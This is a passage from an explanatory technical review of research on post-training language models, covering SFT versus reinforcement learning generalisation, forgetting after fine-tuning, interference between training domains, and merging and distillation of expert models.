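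| Task | Change in the test | Start | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Values of face cards | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images | Values of face cards | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation as text | Direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images | Direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images | Colour of suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
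| Navigation with images | City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in every row of the table, while SFT reduced it. But when the rules changed, most of the difference came from SFT's large drop. Reinforcement learning added only 3.5 points on the text version of the card game, and even that gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. The improvement on the new rule was 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.48 with one.

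Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning depended on SFT. Without it, the base model's output rambled so much that the checker could not extract an answer, and no run improved. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this, though a less overtrained model may recover. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of DNA, RNA and protein tasks, reinforcement learning started from the best SFT checkpoints and improved results most on out-of-distribution data. Most of the improvement came in the first few passes through the training set.

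### What happens when SFT gets better examples

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that SFT failed because its prompts never changed. If every training prompt says that a jack counts as 10, the model can ignore that sentence and still give the right answer.

One test used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The trained model was instructed to use new symbols for its moves, such as 1 for up, but the scorer still accepted only the old words, so a model that followed the instruction would fail. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time, so it was still solving the puzzles but ignoring the instruction.

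The researchers then improved the SFT data by giving the moves random names in each prompt and adding worked reasoning to the answers. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column averages three tests with renamed moves, and the last column shows results on a larger grid with two boxes instead of one.

| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed moves | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
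| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 9% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 90% | 67% | 10% |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the instructions but did not help with harder puzzles, which required worked reasoning. The card game gave similar results. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, a Llama model solved none of the problems after answer-only SFT, 89% after SFT with varied prompts and worked reasoning, and 76% after reinforcement learning. The main exception was the game with five cards instead of four, where Llama solved 37% after reinforcement learning and 23% after that SFT.

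These results show that SFT can generalise, but not that it is better than reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues report no run that combined reinforcement learning with varied prompts. Their reinforcement learning was also weak in places, with Llama solving only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles. They chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score across the tests, including the out-of-distribution ones, which a developer could not do for an unforeseen domain.

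The worked reasoning also came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on each task. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones. SFT therefore trained a model to imitate what another had already learned through reinforcement learning. Passing on a skill this way takes little compute, but someone still has to train the first model.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Chu and colleagues' SFT data had one fixed rule per task, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that it lacked long worked reasoning. That paper adds that other comparisons trained SFT only briefly, or measured whether a model kept its old skills rather than gained new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the explanation in the data, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT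 examples. Reinforcement learning with GRPO already does some filtering, because prompts that the policy always passes or always fails give no training signal.

### Is judging easier than producing?

One explanation for RLHF's advantage is that people find it easier to recognise a good response than to write one. A reward model might likewise remain accurate on inputs where the SFT model no longer writes well.

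Kirk and colleagues' summarisation results partly support this. Their reward model matched human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles. People also agreed with one another less about news summaries, so the reward model may have lost almost no real accuracy. Best-of-16, which uses the reward model to choose among 16 summaries without further training, had the same generalisation gap as SFT. This suggests that the language model wrote worse summaries of news articles, but the reward model was no worse at judging them.

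However, reward models do not always transfer this well. LeVine and colleagues' reward model became less accurate when the summaries were in another language. The explanation also can't account for Chu and colleagues' results, because they used an automatic check, which is equally accurate on every card game. And if the reward model's accuracy were the full explanation, best-of-16 should have matched RLHF on instructions, but it did worse.

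### The alignment tax and drift from the starting model

Tuning can also damage skills that it was not meant to change, a loss often called the alignment tax. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with automatic checks and no KL penalty. They then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. With GRPO, the old skills stayed nearly unchanged as the model learned the new task. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing many of the old skills, most sharply after training on mathematics.

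Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that might explain this. The policy learns from its own responses, and it learns from bad responses as well as good ones. To separate these, the researchers ran four methods on the science questions:

| Method | Learns from its own responses | Learns from bad responses | Keeps old skills well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 otherwise | Yes | No | Yes |
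| SimPO, which compares good and bad examples | No | Yes | No |
| SFT | No | No | No |

The important factor was that the model learned from its own responses. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning that simply removes the wrong answers leaves A at 83% and B at 17%, a KL divergence of 0.51 from the starting model. SFT on examples that all say B moves the model entirely to B, a divergence of 2.30. Both models are always right, but the second has changed far more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the correct policy closest to its starting point.

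They also found that this distance, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. The best predictor was a KL divergence averaged over the starting model's responses instead of the trained model's. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, they calculated which correct labels lay closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than the reinforcement learning had. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the model's final distribution than on the training algorithm.

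This is strong evidence about keeping old skills but weaker evidence about handling new inputs. When Lin and colleagues penalised SFT for moving away from the starting model, it helped with changed instructions, but less than varied prompts did. In Kirk and colleagues' RLHF experiments, a stronger penalty generally made the summaries worse. Staying close to the starting model preserves existing skills, but it can't train the model to use an instruction that isn't needed to fit the training data.

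Research on the models' internals is consistent with these findings. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that SFT quickly adds specialised internal features, whereas reinforcement learning largely preserves the base model's features. Disabling a small set of features made the reinforcement-learning model worse, and amplifying the same features in the base model improved its results on unseen tasks.

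RLHF could cause a greater loss of existing abilities (the "alignment tax") than these experiments suggest. With a pass-or-fail check, the reward stops pushing the policy to change once every answer is correct. But a reward model can nearly always give a slightly higher score, so the policy can keep drifting, and the KL penalty has to limit that drift.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Reinforcement learning on one task doesn't always preserve other skills. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one text-based environment at a time, then tested it in the others. The four environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), SciWorld (laboratory experiments) and Sokoban. Automatic checks determined success.

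The base model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the researchers first trained it with SFT on expert SciWorld demonstrations mixed with its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the SFT model's success rates before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
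| ALFWorld | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – |

All twelve results in unfamiliar environments were worse than the starting model's, even though each run greatly improved performance in its own environment. This shows that an agent can lose skills even when it learns from its own responses. It doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, because there was no equivalent SFT run, which might have lost more.

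SciWorld was the best training environment for preserving performance elsewhere, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Two properties seemed to predict this ranking, the amount of information in each observation and the difficulty of planning, measured by steps per attempt. Observations averaged 1,572 characters in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the others. Attempts averaged 33.9 steps in WebShop and at least 42 in the others. SciWorld and Sokoban were high on both measures. Realism mattered less, since training on abstract Sokoban puzzles left the model better at laboratory tasks than training on household chores did.

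Four environments are too few to establish two causes, and the researchers call this evidence indicative, so they changed one of the properties directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to the observations, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the task. From the starting point in the table, this raised total success in the unfamiliar environments by a relative 7.0% after training in ALFWorld, 33.4% after WebShop and 5.7% after Sokoban. After WebShop training, for example, success in ALFWorld rose from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the starting model's rate. But from another starting point, without the SFT stage, the added details lowered success in Sokoban from 14.0% to 11.2% after ALFWorld training.

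The irrelevant details may help for the same reason as Lin and colleagues' varied prompts. Both make it harder for a model to succeed by relying on something that never changes during training. If so, the benefit comes from learning to pick out what matters, and longer observations alone may not help.

SFT before reinforcement learning reduced the loss of performance in environments the SFT data covered, but worsened performance in those it left out. After WebShop training, success in ALFWorld fell by 58% without the SFT stage and 22% with it. In Sokoban, which the SFT data left out, success rose by 2% without the SFT stage and fell by 36% with it. Step-by-step reasoning also helped preserve performance in unfamiliar environments, though it did not improve scores in the training environment.

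### What a theorem can promise

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a limit on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one. Let n be the number of training prompts. Under the theorem's assumptions, the shortfall in average reward, after the KL penalty, is at most of order

n^(−1/2)

apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts therefore roughly halve the limit. This holds for a policy that has fully converged on its training prompts. For one-prompt-at-a-time gradient updates, the proof needs about n⁴ steps to give the same guarantee, or a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts, so it does not describe practical training times.

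The theorem assumes that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of a response's numerical features, such as accuracy and brevity. It also assumes that training uses the true reward, so it doesn't account for errors in a reward model learned from human comparisons. It concerns performance on new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, which is called in-distribution generalisation.

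The crucial assumption, feature coverage, is that the features of any possible response are almost entirely a combination of features that varied between responses during training, and that whatever is left over shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Li and colleagues confirmed the predicted rate in simulations that met this condition, but did not test whether real language models meet it.

An unseen domain can easily break the condition, because it may depend on a feature that never varied in training. Suppose an assistant trains only on summaries, which differ in accuracy and brevity. In the invoice job, it also matters whether the assistant emails only customers who owe money. Training on summaries can't teach the assistant how much weight to give that. The same problem can occur within a single task. If a jack counts as 10 in every training prompt, a response that reads the rule and one that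 assumes it earn the same reward. In both cases, adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because the missing feature still doesn't vary.

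## When one model is trained on several domains, do they help or harm each other?

If a feature never varies in the training prompts, the obvious remedy is to add other kinds of task. An assistant that practises invoice jobs as well as summaries can learn which customers to email. But every task uses the same weights, so an update that improves the assistant's code may also change its summaries. Researchers use "transfer" to mean a gain in one domain from training on another, and "interference" to mean a loss.

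### Gradient conflict

Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of its reward, which is the direction that raises the reward fastest, is (4, 1) for code and (−1, 1) for summaries. A small update to the weights changes the reward in each domain by roughly the dot product of that domain's gradient and the update, which we get by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

Training on an even mix of the two domains follows the average gradient, (1.5, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the weights move by (0.15, 0.1), and the rewards change by:

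code: 4 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.1 = +0.70

summaries: −1 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.05

The summaries get worse even though they supply half the training data.

The two gradients conflict because their dot product, −3, is negative. Researchers usually divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients to get the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is −0.51. The loss results from both this conflict and the difference in length, since code's gradient is nearly three times as long and dominates the average. If the gradients were equally long, their average would improve both domains unless they pointed in exactly opposite directions.

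Gradient surgery removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. The code gradient becomes (2.5, 2.5) and the summary gradient becomes about (−0.29, 1.18). A step of the same size along their average raises the code reward by 0.63, slightly less than without surgery, and the summary reward by 0.07.

### Uneven transfer and the order of training

A language model has billions of weights and is trained over thousands of steps, so only experiments can show how much its domains interfere. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no instruction tuning, on 5,000 problems from each of four domains: mathematics, multiple-choice science, puzzles of 36 types, and logic problems about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. They used GRPO and checked answers automatically. The table shows how many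 percentage points each kind of training added to accuracy in each domain.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Transfer between domains was always positive but very uneven. Training on logic problems improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, while mathematics training helped little with logic. The researchers suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so any reinforcement learning could bring out that ability, whereas logic and puzzles were less familiar.

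Some of this transfer may come from the model learning to finish with a clear answer, without getting any better at science. The science test, GPQA, offers four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The base model scored about 10%, which means it often failed to give a usable answer. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6%, still below guessing.

Yang and colleagues then trained models on two domains in sequence, and the order made a large difference. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. In the opposite order, the model scored 40.8% on science and 83.3% on mathematics, each slightly higher than after training on that domain alone. Science and logic interfered in both orders. Logic accuracy was 88.1% after logic training alone, 83.0% when science followed it and 80.5%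 when science came first.

With three domains, the best and worst orders were 13 points apart on average:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each domain | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| All three mixed together | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

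Mixed training had the highest average because it did so well on logic, though its mathematics performance fell slightly. It also came first when puzzles replaced logic. In both sets of three domains, every order that placed mathematics before science beat every order that placed science before mathematics. The researchers do not explain why in detail.

Order matters outside mathematics and science too. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model in six social environments, one after another, using PPO. A random order gave a final score of 0.584, and an order chosen to transfer badly gave 0.562. Yet a skill learned first is not always lost. In an order chosen to encourage transfer, the model learned calendar scheduling first and still scored 0.742 on it at the end, well above the 0.540 of a model trained only on scheduling.

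### Mixing, merging and distillation

Developers can avoid choosing an order by mixing the domains, as above, or by training a separate expert for each and then combining the experts. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares these options, starting from the same base model as Yang and colleagues. The researchers first trained it with SFT on 14 million examples, then used GRPO with automatic checks in five domains: mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use.

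Merging experts' weights is the way to combine them that takes the least compute, because it needs no further training. The experts must have the same architecture, and merging combines their changes from the shared SFT model. Suppose five experts changed one weight by +0.05, +0.04, −0.01, 0 and 0. The plain average is +0.016, so the changes that two experts relied on shrink by more than half. Ties-merging discards the smallest changes, chooses the dominant sign and averages only the changes that agree with it, which gives +0.045 in this example. Across nine benchmarks, the SFT model averaged 48.0, plain averaging reached 53.7 and Ties-merging reached 61.0.

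On-policy distillation trains a single student to behave like the experts. The student writes a response to a prompt, and the expert for that prompt's domain calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The signal for a token is

log (expert's probability / student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the expert gives it 0.4, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the expert gives it 0.05, the signal is −1.39. Every token gets its own signal, so the student can learn even from prompts where every response earns the same reward and GRPO therefore provides no signal.

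On-policy distillation also differs from SFT on the experts' responses because the student learns on its own responses. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that such SFT gives the student no guidance on the situations its own mistakes lead it into. In *To Mix or To Merge*, however, the benefit was small, with on-policy distillation averaging 61.6 and SFT 60.5.

The table compares the main options on one benchmark per domain.

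| Training | Mathematics | Code | Science | Instructions | Tool use | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.0 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.4 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| Expert in that domain | 77.7 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 59.5 | 59.1 | – |
| Experts combined by distillation | 80.6 | 63.3 | 55.2 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 61.6 |
| Mixed training | 81.2 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 61.2 |

Mixed training nearly matched distillation and took 58.3% of the GPU hours, when distillation's total includes training the experts. It also beat the experts in mathematics, instruction following and tool use, although it used half as many prompts as the five experts combined. Instruction-following training alone raised the mathematics score from 56.0 to 67.8. Tool use was the exception, since no other domain alone improved it by even one point. But mixed training that included tool-use tasks worked better for tool use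 than training on those tasks alone, so the other domains helped once the model had some practice with tools.

The mixed model was much worse, however, at judging its own answers. When the researchers asked each model to read its own reasoning and decide whether the answer was right, the SFT model averaged 83.3, the distilled model 81.0 and the mixed model 58.1. On instruction following, the score fell from 72.3 to 27.5. Training did not reward this skill, and the nine benchmarks did not show the decline. An assistant that works through forty steps may well need the skill, so benchmark scores can make mixed training look safer than it is.

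### Adding chat and creative writing

A general assistant also has to do tasks that no program can check. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. A language model judged the writing, so the rewards were of more than one kind.

| Stage or method | Mathematics | Code | Questions | Writing | Average |
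|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After mathematics stage | 66.5 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 81.4 | 64.8 |
| After question stage | 59.9 | 51.0 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 63.8 |
| After writing stage | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 | 64.3 |
| Short return to mathematics | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |
| All four mixed | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 65.6 |
| Separate expert for each | 66.8 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 67.3 |

The model's mathematics score fell by almost 9 points after the mathematics stage, mostly during question-answering training, while its code score barely changed. A short return to mathematics training recovered nearly all of the loss but lowered the writing score by about half a point. The resulting model had the best average score of the single models, though the researchers ran each experiment only once and warn against reading much into small differences.

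In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) found more widespread but smaller losses with mathematics, chat and instruction following. A language model scored the chat responses, and automatic checks scored the rest. Training Qwen3-4B on only one domain usually made it slightly worse at the others. For example, chat training lowered the mathematics average from 53.5 to 51.6, and mathematics training lowered chat from 37.9 to 37.0. The order of training mostly affected the balance between chat and mathematics. The model scored 44.9 on chat and 60.3 on mathematics when chat came last, compared with 42.1 and 62.3 when mathematics came last. The average over all eight benchmarks was 48.3 either way.

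Whether two domains help each other can also depend on how far training has progressed. Chat training raised the untrained model's instruction-following score from 28.7 to 30.7, but lowered the score from 38.6 to 36.9 in a model that had just trained on instruction following. A model with little skill in a domain has little room to get worse when its weights change, whereas almost any change may hurt a model that has just reached its best.

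### Why the studies disagree

Yang and colleagues found severe interference between domains and *To Mix or To Merge* found very little, but the two papers mostly tested different things. Yang and colleagues saw the worst losses when they trained on one domain after another, which *To Mix or To Merge* did not try. In both papers, training on a mix of domains worked about as well on average as training on each separately, or better.

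Prior SFT probably explains some of the remaining difference. Yang and colleagues' model was still learning to give usable answers, which exaggerates how much skill it can gain from an unrelated domain and how much it can lose. But the order of training can still harm a model that has had SFT. Ding and colleagues started with a model that its developer had already tuned for reasoning, and training it on question answering still lowered its mathematics score by 6.6 points.

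Mixing domains looks less harmless when one of them is chat. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the mixed model trailed separate experts by 1.6 points in mathematics, 1.8 in chat and almost 3 in instruction following. Ding and colleagues' mixed model also trailed the experts in every domain except writing. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on an equal mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. Ordinary GRPO raised its chat score from 63.9 to 69.0 but cut its code score from 33.1 to 26.0.

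Chat may be the cause of this, because its reward comes from a model's judgement and favours a different style of response. But these experiments also differ from *To Mix or To Merge* in their starting models, amounts of training and methods. Ding and colleagues' mixed model also lost the most in code, which has little obvious conflict with creative writing. A more convincing test would train one SFT model on the same mixture with and without chat, giving every other domain the same amount of training in both runs.

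### Damage that gradients do not predict

Ding and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of different domains during mixed training. For mathematics and question answering, it stayed close to zero. By this measure the two domains were almost unrelated, yet training on question answering damaged mathematics more than any other stage did. Developers who intervene only when the cosine becomes negative could therefore miss this kind of interference.

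Part of the explanation is that the cosine describes only the start of a move. Ding and colleagues write the change in mathematics loss after later training as

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the total change in the weights, g is the gradient of the mathematics loss before that change, and H describes how sharply the loss curves along the way. If the model has just finished learning mathematics, g is close to zero and predicts almost no damage. The second term can still be large. Suppose the loss is ½(100x² + y²), which is lowest where x and y are both zero. There the gradient is zero, so no direction looks dangerous. But moving 0.1 along y raises the loss by 0.005, and moving 0.1 along x raises it by 0.5.

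The researchers examined individual neurons to find the sensitive directions. Training on mathematics and training on question answering changed mostly different neurons, but the model used many of the same neurons to produce answers in both domains. Question-answering training could therefore disrupt mathematics by changing neurons the model needed for it, even if mathematics training had not changed them. The researchers selected neurons that the model used in both domains, that question-answering training had changed a lot, and that training in the two domains had changed in different directions. Undoing the later changes to these neurons, 1.3% of those available, recovered 20% of the lost mathematics accuracy. Undoing the same number of randomly chosen changes recovered none. Undoing a broader selection of 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57% and lowered question-answering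 performance by only 0.13 points.

This is good evidence that the damage was partly local, but the evidence for the curvature explanation is weaker. Before question-answering training, the mathematics loss curved 4.5 times as sharply in the selected direction as in a comparable random one. By the end, the curvature in the selected direction was negative, so the whole run can't be described simply as a model leaving the bottom of a valley in the loss.

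Lin and colleagues propose a different measure, based on outputs. They take a mathematics update followed by a chat update, and check what each one does to the probability of every token in a set of mathematics responses. Let u be the change in a token's log-probability from the first update and d the change from the second. Their measure of backtracking is the average over all tokens of

(−u) × d

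where a token counts only if u is negative and d is positive, and otherwise contributes zero. If mathematics training lowers a token's log-probability by 0.3 and chat training raises it by 0.2, the token contributes 0.06. The measure thus captures how far the chat update restores tokens that the mathematics update had just made less likely. It ignores the opposite kind of reversal, in which chat training suppresses tokens that mathematics had encouraged, because the researchers' method does not target it.

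They repeated this pair of updates 32 times from the same 4-billion-parameter model, using different prompts and responses each time. They measured damage as the drop in the probability the model assigned to a separate set of mathematics responses. Backtracking had a rank correlation of 0.40 with damage, compared with −0.19 for gradient conflict measured before the updates. Some pairs with aligned gradients still did substantial damage.

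The correlation of 0.40 is modest. Its square is 0.16, so backtracking accounts for about a sixth of the variation in how the runs ranked. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.69, so the relationship could be very weak. The experiment also updated only 2.5% of the model's parameters, and measured probabilities after two steps instead of accuracy after a full run. It is stronger evidence that damage can occur even when gradients are aligned than that backtracking can serve as a warning signal.

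A developer also needs the warning before the second update, when d is still unknown. Lin and colleagues' training method, OSOL, therefore relies on u alone. At each step it gives one domain more weight than the others. Within that domain, it penalises the model for restoring tokens that the previous update made less likely, most strongly for those that fell furthest. The researchers tested how well ranking tokens by the size of their fall identifies those that will rebound. The ranking scored 0.567, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

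Even so, OSOL did well in full training on the 30-billion-parameter model. Its average across the four domains was 48.2, compared with 43.0 for ordinary GRPO and 45.6 for a form of gradient surgery, the strongest alternative. The gain over gradient surgery was 2.6 points, or 5.7% in relative terms, and nearly two-thirds of it came from code. Instruction following finished at 19.3, below the untrained model's 21.0. On an 8-billion-parameter model, OSOL beat the best alternative, ordinary GRPO with a small KL penalty, by only 0.9%.

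Results from the same smaller model give some idea of which part of the method matters. Ordinary GRPO averaged 35.1, giving one domain more weight at each step raised this to 36.0, and adding the token penalties raised it to 37.4. When the researchers assigned the penalties to random tokens, the average fell to 18.4, below the untrained model's 22.4. They take this as evidence that choosing the right tokens is essential. But the penalties are small, so a drop that large looks more like a collapsed training run, which would be weak evidence of how well the method chooses tokens.

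### Preventing interference or repairing it

Zhang and colleagues try to prevent the damage while training on one domain after another, rather than repair it afterwards with short retraining. After each stage, their method records the main directions in which the weights moved. In later stages, it multiplies any part of an update that follows those directions by 1.2 and any part that opposes them by 0.2, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if an earlier stage moved the weights in the direction (1, 0), a later update of (−0.5, 0.8) becomes (−0.1, 0.8). The model can still learn the new domain while undoing much less of what it learned from the old one.

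On Qwen3-4B, the complete system averaged 50.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for mixed training, 49.3 for gradient surgery and 49.8 for distillation from earlier checkpoints. Part of its advantage came from a better judge of chat responses, which varies the scoring method by prompt. With a plain judge, the same protection against interference averaged 49.5, slightly below distillation. Improving the chat reward therefore contributed about as much as protecting old skills, and some of what looks like interference between domains may come from a poor reward in one of them.

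Both methods require the developer to know which skills to protect. Zhang and colleagues protect the domains they have already trained on, and Ding and colleagues returned to mathematics because a benchmark showed it had declined. Neither method would have detected the loss of self-checking in *To Mix or To Merge*, because self-checking was not a training domain and did not appear in the benchmark scores.

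### What open-weight developers do

Many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now train experts separately and combine them by distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from more than ten experts. Each expert first went through SFT and GRPO in its own domain. The student then minimises

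Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ expert i)

where wᵢ is the weight given to expert i. DeepSeek says this avoids the loss of performance common in weight merging and mixed training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes the same approach with twelve experts, and *Motif 3* (2026) with seven.

Two reports describe broadly similar difficulties in training one model on several domains. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) says that mixed training has to reconcile updates that may compete, while training on the domains in sequence can make the result depend on their order. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says that its developers found it hard to achieve good performance across domains with mixed reinforcement learning, so they chose distillation.

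Others keep training in sequence and use distillation to restore the skills this damages. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that optimising for one objective after another can gradually erode earlier skills, so its last training stage distils the final checkpoints of earlier stages back into the model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning resists such forgetting because the model learns from its own responses. It warns that forgetting can still occur when rewards conflict, for example when one domain favours short answers and another detailed reasoning. Its training covers general domains, including human preferences, before specialised ones such as mathematics and code.

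Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), gives one of the few reports of interference involving RLHF itself, a conflict between following instructions strictly and satisfying human preferences. The developers chose a training order that limited such conflicts, mixed domains that did not conflict, and used distillation to recover benchmark scores that had fallen.

These reports show what developers prefer, but they are weaker evidence that distillation gives better models. In the controlled comparison in *To Mix or To Merge*, distillation beat mixed training by only 0.4 points and Ties-merging by 0.6. Developers may choose distillation more for convenience than for performance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that developers can train and evaluate each expert independently before combining them. A team can then improve the code expert without repeating the work on the other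 experts, or choose a different reward and response length for each domain.

Distillation can also give the student a noisy signal when it uses only the expert's probability for the token the student sampled. DeepSeek says this often makes training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. That takes much more memory. *Motif 3* describes using only the sampled token, with a correction for differences between the generation and training engines.

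Domains can also compete during distillation, much as they do when their rewards have different scales. If the mathematics expert typically differs from the student by 1.0 in log-probability and the chat expert by 0.2, mathematics has five times as much influence on the student. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) measures the size of these differences in every batch and rescales each domain towards a common level, and *Open-MOPD* (2026) also tries to balance the updates that different domains receive. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) combines two of the methods above, merging the experts' weights to create the student and then improving it by distillation.

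For a general assistant, the hardest part may be deciding which expert should supervise a prompt. Beam has one expert for reasoning and tool use and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, and the type of task determines which one the student learns from. The invoice job would presumably go to the first expert. If an email in the mailbox asked for help building a bomb, an expert that had not specialised in refusing such requests would then supervise the student's response.

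## Can a model be trained to perform equally across groups nobody has labelled?

Distillation from several experts works only if the developer knows which domain each prompt belongs to. Real requests arrive without labels, and a model's weaknesses may not match domain boundaries. An assistant might debug one programming language well and another badly, or refuse dangerous requests only when they are worded bluntly. Zheng and colleagues posed this problem for RLHF in 2023. Their method looks for groups with different rewards during training and pushes the policy to perform equally well on all of them. Their rewards come from models trained on human preferences, so the results are directly relevant to RLHF.

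### Learning what stays the same

The method builds on invariant learning, which trains a model to rely on patterns that hold in every setting. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so a model can do well using only the background, but it then fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

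Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with as many cows as camels in each. The background matches the animal in 80% of photographs from the first country and 90% from the second, so a rule that uses only the background is right 85% of the time overall. If a rule that uses the animal's shape is right 82% of the time in both countries, ordinary training favours the background rule. But in a third country, where the background matches the animal in only 10% of photographs, the background rule's accuracy falls to 10%, while the shape rule's stays at 82%.

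The difference between the first two countries gives the shortcut away. Grass means a cow 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, so no single way of reading the background is best in both. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a set of features, Φ, for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. In practice, they minimise

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ)²]

where Rₑ, the risk, is the average error in environment e. The slope measures how fast that error would change if the model's outputs were scaled up or down for that environment alone. It is zero when no such adjustment would help. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses a simpler penalty, the variance of the risk between environments. The background rule has error rates of 20% and 10%, whereas the shape rule has 18% in both and so pays no penalty.

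Both methods require a label saying which environment each example came from. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) describes a way to infer these labels. The method trains an ordinary model, freezes it, and sorts the training examples into two groups for which the model's predictions are as far from invariant as possible. It then trains a new model using those groups. In a test on photographs of land birds and water birds, one group contained most of the birds shown against their usual background, and the other contained most of the rest. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Training with the true group labels raised accuracy on the hardest combination to 84.6%.

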